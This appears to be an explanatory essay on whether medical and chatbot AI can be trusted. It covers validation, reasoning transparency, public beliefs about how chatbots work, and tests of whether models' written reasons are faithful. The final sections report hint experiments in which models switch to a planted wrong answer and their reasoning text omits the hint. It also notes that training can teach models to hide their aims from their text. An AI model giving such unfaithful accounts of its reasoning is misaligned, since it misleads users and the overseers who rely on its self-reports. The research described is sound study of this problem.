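A test result can also go out of date when a hospital buys a new scanner, treats a different population or installs an update that changes how the system behaves. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes models that became unstable and worked unequally across patient groups once hospitals used them. It adds that explanations, which people often turn to for reassurance, do not fully solve these problems.

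London's proposal includes regular audits after a system goes into use. Clinicians, researchers and hospital leaders in Kuo and colleagues' review also wanted local testing, so that a hospital could adjust a system to its own patients. For the Copenhagen system, Amann and colleagues recommend testing on every dialect and accent in Denmark, including those of minorities. If developers can't get enough recordings of a dialect, the system should at least detect when it cannot process the caller's speech, alert the dispatcher and make no prediction.

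Monitoring works best when the right answer soon becomes known. An emergency service can find out within hours whether a caller's relative had a cardiac arrest, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. Sometimes the prediction also changes the outcome. If a system warns that a patient will deteriorate, and she recovers after her doctors treat her, no one can tell from the record whether the warning was right.

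General-purpose chatbots are even harder to judge by tested performance, because they have no single task to test. The same person may ask one about a rash, a lease and a child's homework, and its error rate on one kind of question is a poor guide to its error rate on the others. Developers can test common uses separately, and a hospital can approve a chatbot for one of them, such as summarising notes. But restricting chatbots to tested tasks would prohibit much of what people use them for.

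Some decisions call for reasons even when a system performs excellently. Babic and colleagues make an exception for a system that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines. They would prefer a readable model for this, even if it were less accurate, because the people competing for treatment are owed a fair procedure. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) accepts much of what London says about uncertainty in medicine, but also argues that fairness in allocating medical resources requires explanations.

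For most other medical uses, people who hold this view think the public should learn when a system is reliable and leave its workings to specialists. The leaflet in a box of tablets is a fair model. Patients learn from it what the drug is for, who should not take it and what can go wrong, and they can use the drug safely without knowing any chemistry. A patient given an AI diagnosis would need to know whether anyone had tested the system for that decision on people like her, how often it was wrong, and whether anyone was still checking it. She would also need to notice when no such record exists, as with many of the questions people type into a chatbot.

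## Two views of AI that explains itself in words

Chatbots are a hard case for both views, because people ask them about almost anything. But anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and get reasons in ordinary language within seconds. MYCIN answered WHY by printing the rules it had used, but a language model has no such rules to print, so it generates its reasons the same way it generates its answers.

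### The hopeful view

Hazem Zohny (2025) argues in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* that in some ways they are. His main example is AMIE, a Google research system that talks with patients by text and plans their care over several visits.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes AMIE, an AI system with two parts. One chats with the patient and keeps a running summary of the case. The other searches 627 clinical guideline documents, picks out about six that seem relevant, drafts four care plans and merges them into one. It first writes an analysis of the patient, then a set of goals, then the recommended steps with citations to the guidelines. For a suspected pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that can raise blood pressure, AMIE cited one document from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, and another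 from BMJ Best Practice.

Zohny calls this "reasoning transparency", meaning that a system can set out in ordinary language the steps and justifications behind an output. He distinguishes it from knowing how the system works internally, what data its developers trained it on, or who is responsible for it. AMIE's inner workings are as opaque as those of any other large network. Zohny compares reading its output to asking a person what she was thinking rather than examining her brain.

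Like London, Zohny points out that doctors can't always say what their judgements are based on. AMIE writes out its reasons every time and links them to guidelines, so a colleague can examine them and object. Zohny adds that AMIE's plans were good. In a study with patient actors, specialists who did not know who had written each plan judged that AMIE's plans followed guidelines more consistently than primary care doctors' plans did. Palepu and colleagues had built the cases around NICE and BMJ guidance, so the study favoured a system that looks guidelines up. The study also tested the plans, and a good plan can come with an inaccurate account of how the system arrived at it.

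Research on how people explain things to each other gives the hopeful view more support. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller found that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but a poor one if they are wondering why she did not turn on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

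People also rarely want every cause. They expect the explainer to select one or two and to answer follow-up questions. Miller imagines a program that identifies spiders and insects in pictures. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider and not a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. When she asks how it determined this, it highlights the legs it counted. She objects that an octopus also has eight legs, and it replies that it classifies only arthropods, the group that includes spiders and insects.

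A list of feature scores doesn't address the alternative the user had in mind, may include a dozen factors, and can't be argued with. A chatbot can address that alternative, keep its explanation short, and respond to objections. For example, a patient whose chatbot recommends a CT scan can ask why she needs that and not an ultrasound, get a short answer, and then mention that she is pregnant. The chatbot can change its advice in response, as a doctor could.

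### The sceptical view

The sceptics accept Miller's account. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, also recommends explanations that answer "why this and not that", include only relevant details and suit what the listener already believes. But an explanation can meet all these recommendations and still be false. Omitting details makes false explanations harder to spot, because every good explanation leaves out most of the causes and a reader can't tell whether the one that mattered is missing. Miller himself notes that an explainer may want to persuade when the listener wants to understand.

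*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) argues that a model's reasoning text does not, on its own, explain how the model reached its answer. By the paper's standard, faithful reasoning text must identify all the factors that made an important difference and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but it need not cover every calculation.

They illustrate this with a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter works out that the third side is 13 and adds the three to get 30. If the question includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model may write out the same steps, change the last line to 32 and never mention the hint. A reader would conclude that the model can't add, when in fact the hint caused the error.

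Barez and colleagues think the design of language models makes such gaps likely. A network runs many calculations at the same time, but text has to present one step after another. To divide 24 by 3, a model might recall the answer, use the 8 times table and do the division all at once, yet its explanation might mention only long division. The evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

Researchers themselves often treat reasoning text as a faithful record of the model's calculation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that involved such text, and added manual checks for fields such as medicine. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the method or the argument for its safety depended on the text being faithful.

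Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University objects even to calling the text "reasoning". In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically train these models by rewarding correct final answers, without checking that the steps are valid. Remarks such as "hmm" and "aha" make the text look like a person's scratch work. An early version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed English and Chinese in its text, so the company gave the released version extra training that made the text easier to read. This training gave readers no new reason to think that the text described the model's calculation.

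Both sides accept that models often do better when they write steps before answering. Each piece of text a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can affect the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues argue only that this effect need not follow the logic a reader sees in the steps. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems, and want researchers to test task by task whether it does.

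Most chatbot users do not see the original reasoning text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Even if the original text were faithful, the summary could leave out something important.

Palod and colleagues argue that language models have reversed an old problem. Earlier AI systems did one job reliably but did not work in terms people could follow, so researchers looked for explanations that would help people understand and trust them. Language models explain themselves readily, but neither the answer nor the explanation is guaranteed to be right. This overstates the contrast, since the older systems also made mistakes, though developers could at least measure how often. Someone who asks a chatbot an unusual question has no such error rate to consult,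 and a fluent explanation may make her less likely to look for one.

The sceptics also have to answer London's complaint about a double standard. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons people give after a decision may reveal little about how they reached it. Barez and colleagues reply that other people can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence. They add that training can teach a model to leave its actual aims out of its text, whereas people are not normally trained to separate what they say from what they think. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal calculations, while inspecting a person's thoughts in the same way would be unacceptable.

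The first reply is weak against AMIE, because a doctor can check its citations. The third describes what researchers may eventually be able to do, since Barez and colleagues say that current tools need a lot of computing power and that even experts can struggle to interpret the results. The point about training is the strongest, because training could make a model's account less reliable than a doctor's.

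### A report or an argument

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Zohny accepts that AMIE may produce some of its reasons after the fact, and says its citations may deserve more weight than its apparent deliberation. Barez and colleagues accept that an unfaithful explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis. They disagree mainly about what a written reason has to do before anyone should call a system transparent.

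A written reason can describe how the system reached its answer, or it can give readers an argument for the answer they can check for themselves. Miller similarly distinguishes between explaining how someone made a decision and justifying it, or showing that it was a good one.

Suppose a woman has one swollen, painful calf after a long flight. An AI system suggests a blood clot, recommends an ultrasound scan and writes that swelling in one leg after hours of sitting is a warning sign. But the system copied the diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and would have given the same answer if she had never flown. The explanation is false as a report of how the system reached its answer, but it is still useful as an argument, because her doctor can examine the leg, ask about the flight and look up the guideline.

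An explanation can also be an accurate report of how the system reached its conclusion but a weak argument for that conclusion. For example, the system might write that it suggested a clot because the patient's referral came from a clinic that treats blood vessels. Her doctor could do little with that information, but a developer would want to know at once, because the system might miss clots in patients referred from elsewhere.

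A good argument is therefore enough for the doctor treating this woman, but anyone investigating the system for hidden faults or bias needs a report. A lender's chatbot might truthfully tell an applicant that her income is low for the loan she wants, when the deciding factor was her neighbourhood. She could check the argument, find nothing wrong with it and never learn that she had grounds to complain.

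In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) call for medical AI that lets doctors understand how it reaches its recommendations and engage with them critically. A language model may allow critical engagement without that understanding, because a doctor can criticise the argument it gives without knowing whether the argument played any part in producing the answer.

Zohny's comparison with doctors is plausible if it is about arguments, since few doctors write out a justification with citations for everything they recommend. But Zohny also writes that AMIE's text lets users follow how the system arrives at its conclusions, and his own caveats weaken that claim. Even the text's order, from analysis to goals to plan, is weak evidence of how AMIE reaches its conclusions, because Google's engineers built the software to impose that order.

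Arguments have to be checked by someone able to do so. The guidelines AMIE cites are typically 30 to 50 pages long, and Palepu and colleagues describe tracing its recommendations back to them as an open problem. A doctor with ten minutes may only have time to confirm that the guideline exists. A patient may not be able to tell whether it applies to her. Even if every statement in an argument is true, the answer can be wrong because the system left out facts that count against it.

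### Showing both sides

One remedy is to have the system present those facts too. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces the idea with two imaginary friends, both with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to do. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, although the names may have influenced their answers.

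Most explainable AI works like Bluster. It recommends something and justifies it, so a user who doubts the recommendation learns little about the alternatives. Miller wants tools that work like Prudence, which he calls "evaluative AI". His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, without choosing between them. The doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), and sees that the lesion's colour, its position on the back, some scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis. The lesion's uneven shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can examine the other diagnoses the same way before deciding.

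Miller argues that this suits the way good decision-makers already work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. Palod and colleagues propose a milder version for language models, which gives the model's answer and then the case for and against it. They compare it to academic peer review, where an editor weighs the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers find in a paper. Researchers, including Le, Miller and colleagues in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), have tested both versions on users.

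Setting out both sides does not make an explanation faithful. A language model generates the case against an answer in the same way as the case for it, and it could write a persuasive objection to a correct diagnosis. Under the proposal, readers treat the text as a set of arguments, so they still need to be able to judge them. The system also keeps some influence over the verdict, because a doctor might not think to ask about melanoma if the skin tool failed to highlight it.

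People who put tested performance first also object that if a system is right more often than the doctor, hiding its verdict could lead to deaths. Miller recommends his approach only where the stakes are fairly high, a person is accountable for the outcome and there is time to explore the options, which would rule out the Copenhagen dispatchers. He also concedes that it takes more effort and that people may ignore the evidence as they have ignored explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. A patient at home may also have no idea how much weight to give an itch compared with a change of colour.

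## What people believe about how AI reaches its answers

A patient who asks a chatbot about an itchy mole may take a confident reply more seriously if she thinks the chatbot looks up the answer in a medical reference work than if she thinks it composes each sentence as it goes. Recent surveys roughly show how common such beliefs are, at least in the United States.

### What the surveys found

In August 2025, the think tank Searchlight Institute and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Punya Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, analysed the full results in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

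| What the chatbot is doing | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing the next words from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Mishra counts only the guessing answer as correct. Regular users of AI did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing guessing and 44% choosing the database. While 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought people typed in the answers to millions of questions. Frequent users did better on this question about how AI learns.

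The four shares in the table add up to 100%, so none of them covers people who didn't know. Yet 42% of the respondents had never used a chatbot, and many of them may never have wondered how one works. The 45% who chose the database may therefore have found it the most plausible of the four options without firmly believing it.

A larger survey from the summer of 2026 suggests that people overrate what they know. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 adults, weighted to match the population but not drawn at random. It found that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. On average, respondents judged 48% of 12 statements about AI correctly. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49% on the statements. Random guessing would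 average 50% if the only choices were "accurate" and "inaccurate", but the scores would look better if people could also answer "not sure".

Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the survey report, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge. But the survey compared daily users with other people and did not follow anyone as they started using AI, so another possible explanation is that confident people use AI more.

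A Pew Research Center study from June 2026 found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to a guide for marketers by Digital Applied (2026). A larger share of adults, 60%, read the AI-written summaries in search results.

People know more about AI's mistakes than about how it works. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. About three-quarters agreed that an AI system's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive. Only 9% agreed with the statement "If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up", while 68% disagreed.

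These results make the Searchlight findings look less alarming. Searchlight's question tested a piece of jargon, and only 51% of respondents knew what it means for an AI system to "hallucinate". Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. But in the survey by Eom and colleagues, far more people knew that AI gives wrong answers than the 40% who said they knew what the term means.

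Mishra worries that people who think chatbots get their answers from a database will trust chatbots too much, because they assume the answers are verified facts. That is plausible, but someone could think this and still expect the database to contain errors. The Searchlight data are public, so a researcher could at least check whether respondents who chose the database answer were also less likely to know that AI makes things up.

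People can know that some AI answers are wrong without knowing which ones. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August 2026, found that only 20% said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

### The answer the pollsters counted as correct

"Guessing the next words" fairly describes one step in how a language model produces text. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the model takes in a piece of text and gives every possible next piece a probability. The program then uses a separate rule to pick one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

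In a hypothetical example, a model would give "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 8% after the words "The capital of Australia is". If the system always picks the most likely word, it will produce "Canberra" every time, but if it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, it will produce "Sydney" about 8 times in 100. The same chatbot can therefore get the same question right one day and wrong the next, whereas a database would normally give the same answer both times.

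Yet Lin includes "LLMs are just autocomplete" among the six misconceptions, because it describes a true feature of these systems as if it were a full account. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, but then they usually train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. This further training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned earlier, so the words it rates as likely are no longer just the ones that would probably come next on a web page.

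Describing the network as predicting the next word also doesn't explain how it chose that word. In the division example from Barez and colleagues, the network would be predicting the next word whether it recalled the answer or worked it out.

The database answer is less wrong than it was a few years ago, because many chatbots can now search the web. The model writes a search query, other software runs it and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer. Someone who has seen a chatbot list the websites it consulted has good reason to say that it looks things up. They would be wrong only about the "exact answer", because the model still composes the reply and can misstate what the pages say.

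The survey's answer options include both plain mistakes and half-truths. 27% of respondents chose the prewritten script or the hidden human writer, which are poor descriptions of any current chatbot. Some of the 45% who chose the database may have noticed something true, and some of the 28% who chose guessing may only have heard the phrase. A survey by Eom and colleagues had a similar problem: 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Both groups are partly right, since a chatbot responds to instructions but nobody tells it which words to write.

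A better survey would ask people to predict what a chatbot will do, such as whether it will give the same answer if asked twice, or how it will respond if asked to summarise a book that doesn't exist. Someone who thinks a chatbot works like a database would expect identical answers and an error message. These predictions would reveal more about how people are likely to use a chatbot than what they call the mechanism.

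### Where the ideas come from

Researchers use the term "folk theory" for an informal idea of how a technology works. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study how ordinary people form folk theories about chatbots. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own use, and compared chatbots with familiar objects. Their theories then shaped how they used chatbots. Focus groups can show which ideas exist and how people reason about them, but not how common each idea is.

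Lin points out that a model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The term "machine learning" might mislead people because it suggests a machine that goes on learning. A user whose chatbot remembers her dog's name may also think the model has just learned it, but the name is probably still in the text of the conversation, or the product has saved it in a separate store and added it to the model's input.

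Earlier machines probably account for much of the rest. Programmers wrote the rules for systems such as MYCIN, and anyone who has used an automated telephone menu has heard prewritten responses. Mishra found that older people were more likely to say that programmers wrote rules for AI, while Generation Z did best. The database idea probably comes from search engines, which also take a question and return an answer in seconds. AI summaries at the top of search results likely reinforce the comparison.

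Conversing with a program encourages people to believe, mistakenly, that it understands them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and thought it understood them, including some who knew how simple it was.

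Current chatbots are far better at conversation than earlier ones, and people disagree about whether they have intentions. In a September 2025 poll, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 37% of 353 American adults said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, and 47% said it does not. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by almost seven percentage points.

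The way language models are presented also affects what people believe about them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, randomly assigned 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as potential companions. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and the researchers got the same result nine months later with 604 people.

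The videos lasted less than five minutes, whereas people see advertisements and news stories for years. But viewers can ignore an advertisement more easily than participants in an experiment can ignore a video. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings of AI's mental capacities, so it may be easier to strengthen people's belief that AI has a mind than to weaken it.

### What makes people ask

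Most people who use a system never ask how it works, and an experiment with a dating site suggests when they start to. For Penn State's *To explain or not?*, researchers invented the site, smartmatch.com, and had 227 single Americans fill in its questionnaire. The site told them that it normally chooses five "Top Picks" for each user. Some participants got five, while others got two or ten, with a note that this was unusual.

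People who got the expected five matches trusted the system without needing to know how it worked. Those who got two or ten wanted an explanation. A simple one was enough to raise the trust of people who got ten, but people who got two needed more detail. The researchers had expected people to accept extra matches without question, and were surprised by their curiosity.

Similarly, clinicians in the studies that Kuo and colleagues reviewed wanted explanations most when an AI system disagreed with them. This habit is sensible when mistakes look odd, but it works badly with chatbots, whose wrong answers often look just like their right ones. A patient who receives a clear, polite but false account of her symptoms sees nothing unexpected that would prompt her to ask where it came from.

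The study also shows that trust may have little to do with quality. The site was fictional, so no one could have learned from its explanations whether its matches were good, yet the explanations raised trust in it.

### Why doctors seem easier to understand

People may also fail to ask because they think they already know. Psychologists measure this illusion of understanding by having participants rate how well they understand something, try to explain in detail how it works, and then rate their understanding again. The larger the drop in the rating, the larger the illusion. Someone who gives herself 6 out of 7 for a zip fastener may drop to 3 after trying to explain what the slider does to the teeth.

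*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) applied the test to skin cancer. According to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin. They rated their understanding of how the scans would be examined, wrote an explanation and rated their understanding again. The average rating for the dermatologist fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while the rating for the algorithm fell only from 3.99 to 3.83. Writing an explanation made participants realize that they understood the dermatologist less well than they had thought, whereas they already knew that they did not understand the algorithm.

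In five experiments with 2,699 people, Cadario and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to use an algorithm than a human provider because they felt they understood the algorithm less well. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* reports a similar pattern for the preparation of intravenous drugs, where patients felt they understood AI less well than humans and trusted it less.

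In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found the same effect in courts and recruitment as well as medicine, using three experiments with about 400 people each. Half the participants rated their understanding immediately, and the other half rated it after trying to explain the decision. The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

| Decision | Human, before explaining | Human, after | Algorithm, before explaining | Algorithm, after |
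| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing a job applicant's video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain decisions lowered people's ratings of how well they understood both the human and the algorithm, but the ratings for the human fell by about twice as much or more. Before explaining, people felt they understood the radiologist 1.5 points better than the algorithm, and afterwards the gap was 0.3. For recruiters it shrank from 1.8 points to 0.8, so people still felt they understood recruiters somewhat better than the algorithm, even after finding how little they could explain.

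Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people work out how other humans decide by imagining how they would decide themselves, and do this less with machines. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is very hard. In the first group, ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points after an attempt to explain, compared with 0.72 for the algorithm. In the second group, ratings for the judge fell by only 0.48. The message had no clear effect on ratings for the algorithm.

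In a third test, ratings for the radiologist normally fell by 1.06 points after people tried to explain, but by only 0.36 if they had first written about how they differed from a radiologist. These two changes in the illusion about humans come to 0.52 and 0.53 in Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect.

These experiments partly explain why the double standard that London complains about appeals to people, but they do not show that doctors and algorithms are equally hard to understand. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked their explanations against what radiologists or algorithms actually do. Ratings may have fallen after the writing task partly because it is hard to write about anything technical. People also know some things about human decision-makers with good reason, such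 as that a tired radiologist may miss something.

### Good predictions from a wrong theory

Ordinary people can have a poor idea of how a complex AI system works and still know what it will do, just as they can use a refrigerator without knowing any thermodynamics.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can predict how social media feed algorithms behave. They wrote 25 algorithms that ranked political posts and showed each of 1,250 people a feed from one of them, without describing how it worked. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

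The researchers expected people to do well only when an algorithm met three conditions: it ranked posts by something that readily comes to mind, that thing was a single coherent idea, and the algorithm applied it roughly as a person would. People were right 85% of the time on average for algorithms that met all three conditions, compared with 54% for the rest.

The complexity of the calculation mattered much less. One of the predictable algorithms used a large language model to score each post for the quality of its writing. People could predict it because their own sense of good writing mostly matched the model's scores. Another algorithm ranked posts by the share of their punctuation that was commas. That rule is easy to apply, but almost nobody thought to look for it, and predictions were close to chance.

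Only 11% of participants described their algorithm correctly or nearly so. Some of the others predicted well with the wrong theory. For example, people who thought the algorithm counted likes, views and reposts did well even when it counted only likes, because popular posts tend to have many of all three. About 8% of all participants were right at least 80% of the time with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule.

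This is good news for feed designers, and it weakens the case for requiring simple models where users only need to know what to expect. It also makes the belief that chatbots look up answers in a database look more useful, since a person who thinks a chatbot looks up the capital of Australia will predict "Canberra" and nearly always be right.

The third condition fails exactly when a chatbot makes a mistake. People predict a system well when it does what they would do, or what they would expect a competent system to do, so their predictions will be worst for its errors.

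### Whether teaching people how AI works would help

Mishra thinks everyone should at least know that AI generates its answers and can confidently produce nonsense. The second experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence that such knowledge changes behaviour. Its 604 participants also used a language model's responses to look for factual information, and those who had seen the video about models as machines were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses.

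Inconsistent answers are easier to catch than false answers that are consistent, though. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people noticed whether a model's response was consistent but were less sensitive to whether it was correct. Consistent false answers are more dangerous, and a lesson in how models generate text may not help people catch them. It is also unclear how long the effect of one short video would last.

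Other ways of explaining AI make people more willing to use it. Cadario and colleagues showed some participants a single diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm assesses a mole from a photograph. The diagram made people feel they understood the algorithm better and made them more willing to use it. The researchers then ran two Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. The first said that the app checks whether moles are cancerous, and the second added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. About 3.3% of people who saw the first advertisement clicked on it, compared with 6.4% for the second.

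Cadario and colleagues welcome this result because they think people are too reluctant to use medical algorithms that work well. But the longer advertisement would have been just as accurate for an app that compares moles badly, so it made readers feel they understood the app without helping them judge whether it was any good.

In Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak's *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, people who merely believed that they could look up an explanation of an algorithm felt that they understood it better, and this could lead them to rely on it without good reason. Chatbot users can always ask for an explanation, so if this finding carries over to them, having that option could make them more trusting even if they never use it.

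Teaching people about AI can raise or lower their trust in it, depending on what they learn. A video about how a model produces text made people warier of one kind of bad answer, while a diagram of how an algorithm correctly classifies moles made them more eager to use it. Neither result shows that people became better at judging which answers to accept.

An experiment could test whether a lesson helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more suspicious, by counting how many of each they accept. Imagine that a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and that people accept 72 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. A lesson that only made them more suspicious might reduce these numbers to 48 and 12. Overreliance would fall by a third, but people would also reject a third of the right answers they used to accept. A lesson that taught them to tell the difference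 might cut the 18 to 9 and leave the 72 unchanged.

The experiment would also need to compare a lesson about the mechanism with a plain warning that one answer in five is wrong, and to test people again some weeks later. If the warning worked just as well, there would be little reason to teach the public about next-word prediction, and a strong argument for giving people a track record instead. The lesson might still help people see where to look for errors, which they couldn't learn from an error rate. For example, someone who knows that a model can write a convincing reference to an article that does not exist has a reason to check a reference but not the capital of Australia.

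## Whether the reasons an AI gives are the ones that produced its answer

Someone who knows that chatbots make things up may still assume that the reasons a chatbot gives are the ones that produced its answer. Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something that should affect the answer if the explanation is faithful, then running the system again.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its answer. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that reflects how the network works should look completely different afterwards. Some methods passed this test, but others produced much the same map as before, because they mostly picked out edges in the picture. A doctor might find such a map convincing just because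 the edges outlined a tumour. A method that passes can still be wrong in other ways. Another test is to cover the coloured region and see whether the output changes, but this is also flawed, because a network trained on ordinary scans may respond to the grey square itself.

### Planting a hint

For written reasons, researchers can plant an influence of their own and see whether the model's text mentions it. This is the hint test:

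1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Suppose it chooses B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to another answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the model now chooses D.
4. Check whether the text the model wrote with its second answer admits that the hint played a part.

The score is the share of answers changed by the hint for which the text mentions the hint's influence. If the hint changes 100 answers out of 500 and the text mentions its influence for 25 of them, the score is 25%. The other 400 questions don't count, so a model that rarely follows hints can still score badly.

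Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. They showed models several example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

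Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning text before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned using the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. When further training led a model to use hints more often, its text mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

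### Twelve models in 2026

Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions on general academic subjects and graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning text mentioned the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases. That rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not consistently higher for larger ones.

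DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its score in Anthropic's, but this doesn't mean the model had become more open about its reasons. Young used more explicit hints and accepted a broader range of statements as admissions, and the online version of the model may have changed.

The score also depends heavily on who or what judges the text. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the text relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor said", counted any text containing one as an admission, and passed the rest to three other language models.

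| What the hint claimed | Admitted, according to the main judge | Admitted, according to the second method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

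The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, is missing because it added no words that a text could mention.

The gap in the professor's row probably comes from texts that mention her opinion but don't present it as the reason for the answer. A model might write that a professor favours D, work through the options and conclude that its own analysis also favours D. The reader would learn the professor's opinion but not how much it influenced the answer. Young did not have people check either method, so it is hard to say which is more accurate.

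The models least often acknowledged the two hints that most resemble ordinary conversation, by the main judge's count. People often tell a chatbot what they suspect before asking for its answer. If a patient writes that her rash is probably shingles and the chatbot agrees, its explanation may describe the rash but leave out the effect of her suggestion.

A model's text may also acknowledge some influences more often than others. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model's text acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave like this, Young's scores would probably have been lower with hints that pointed to correct answers.

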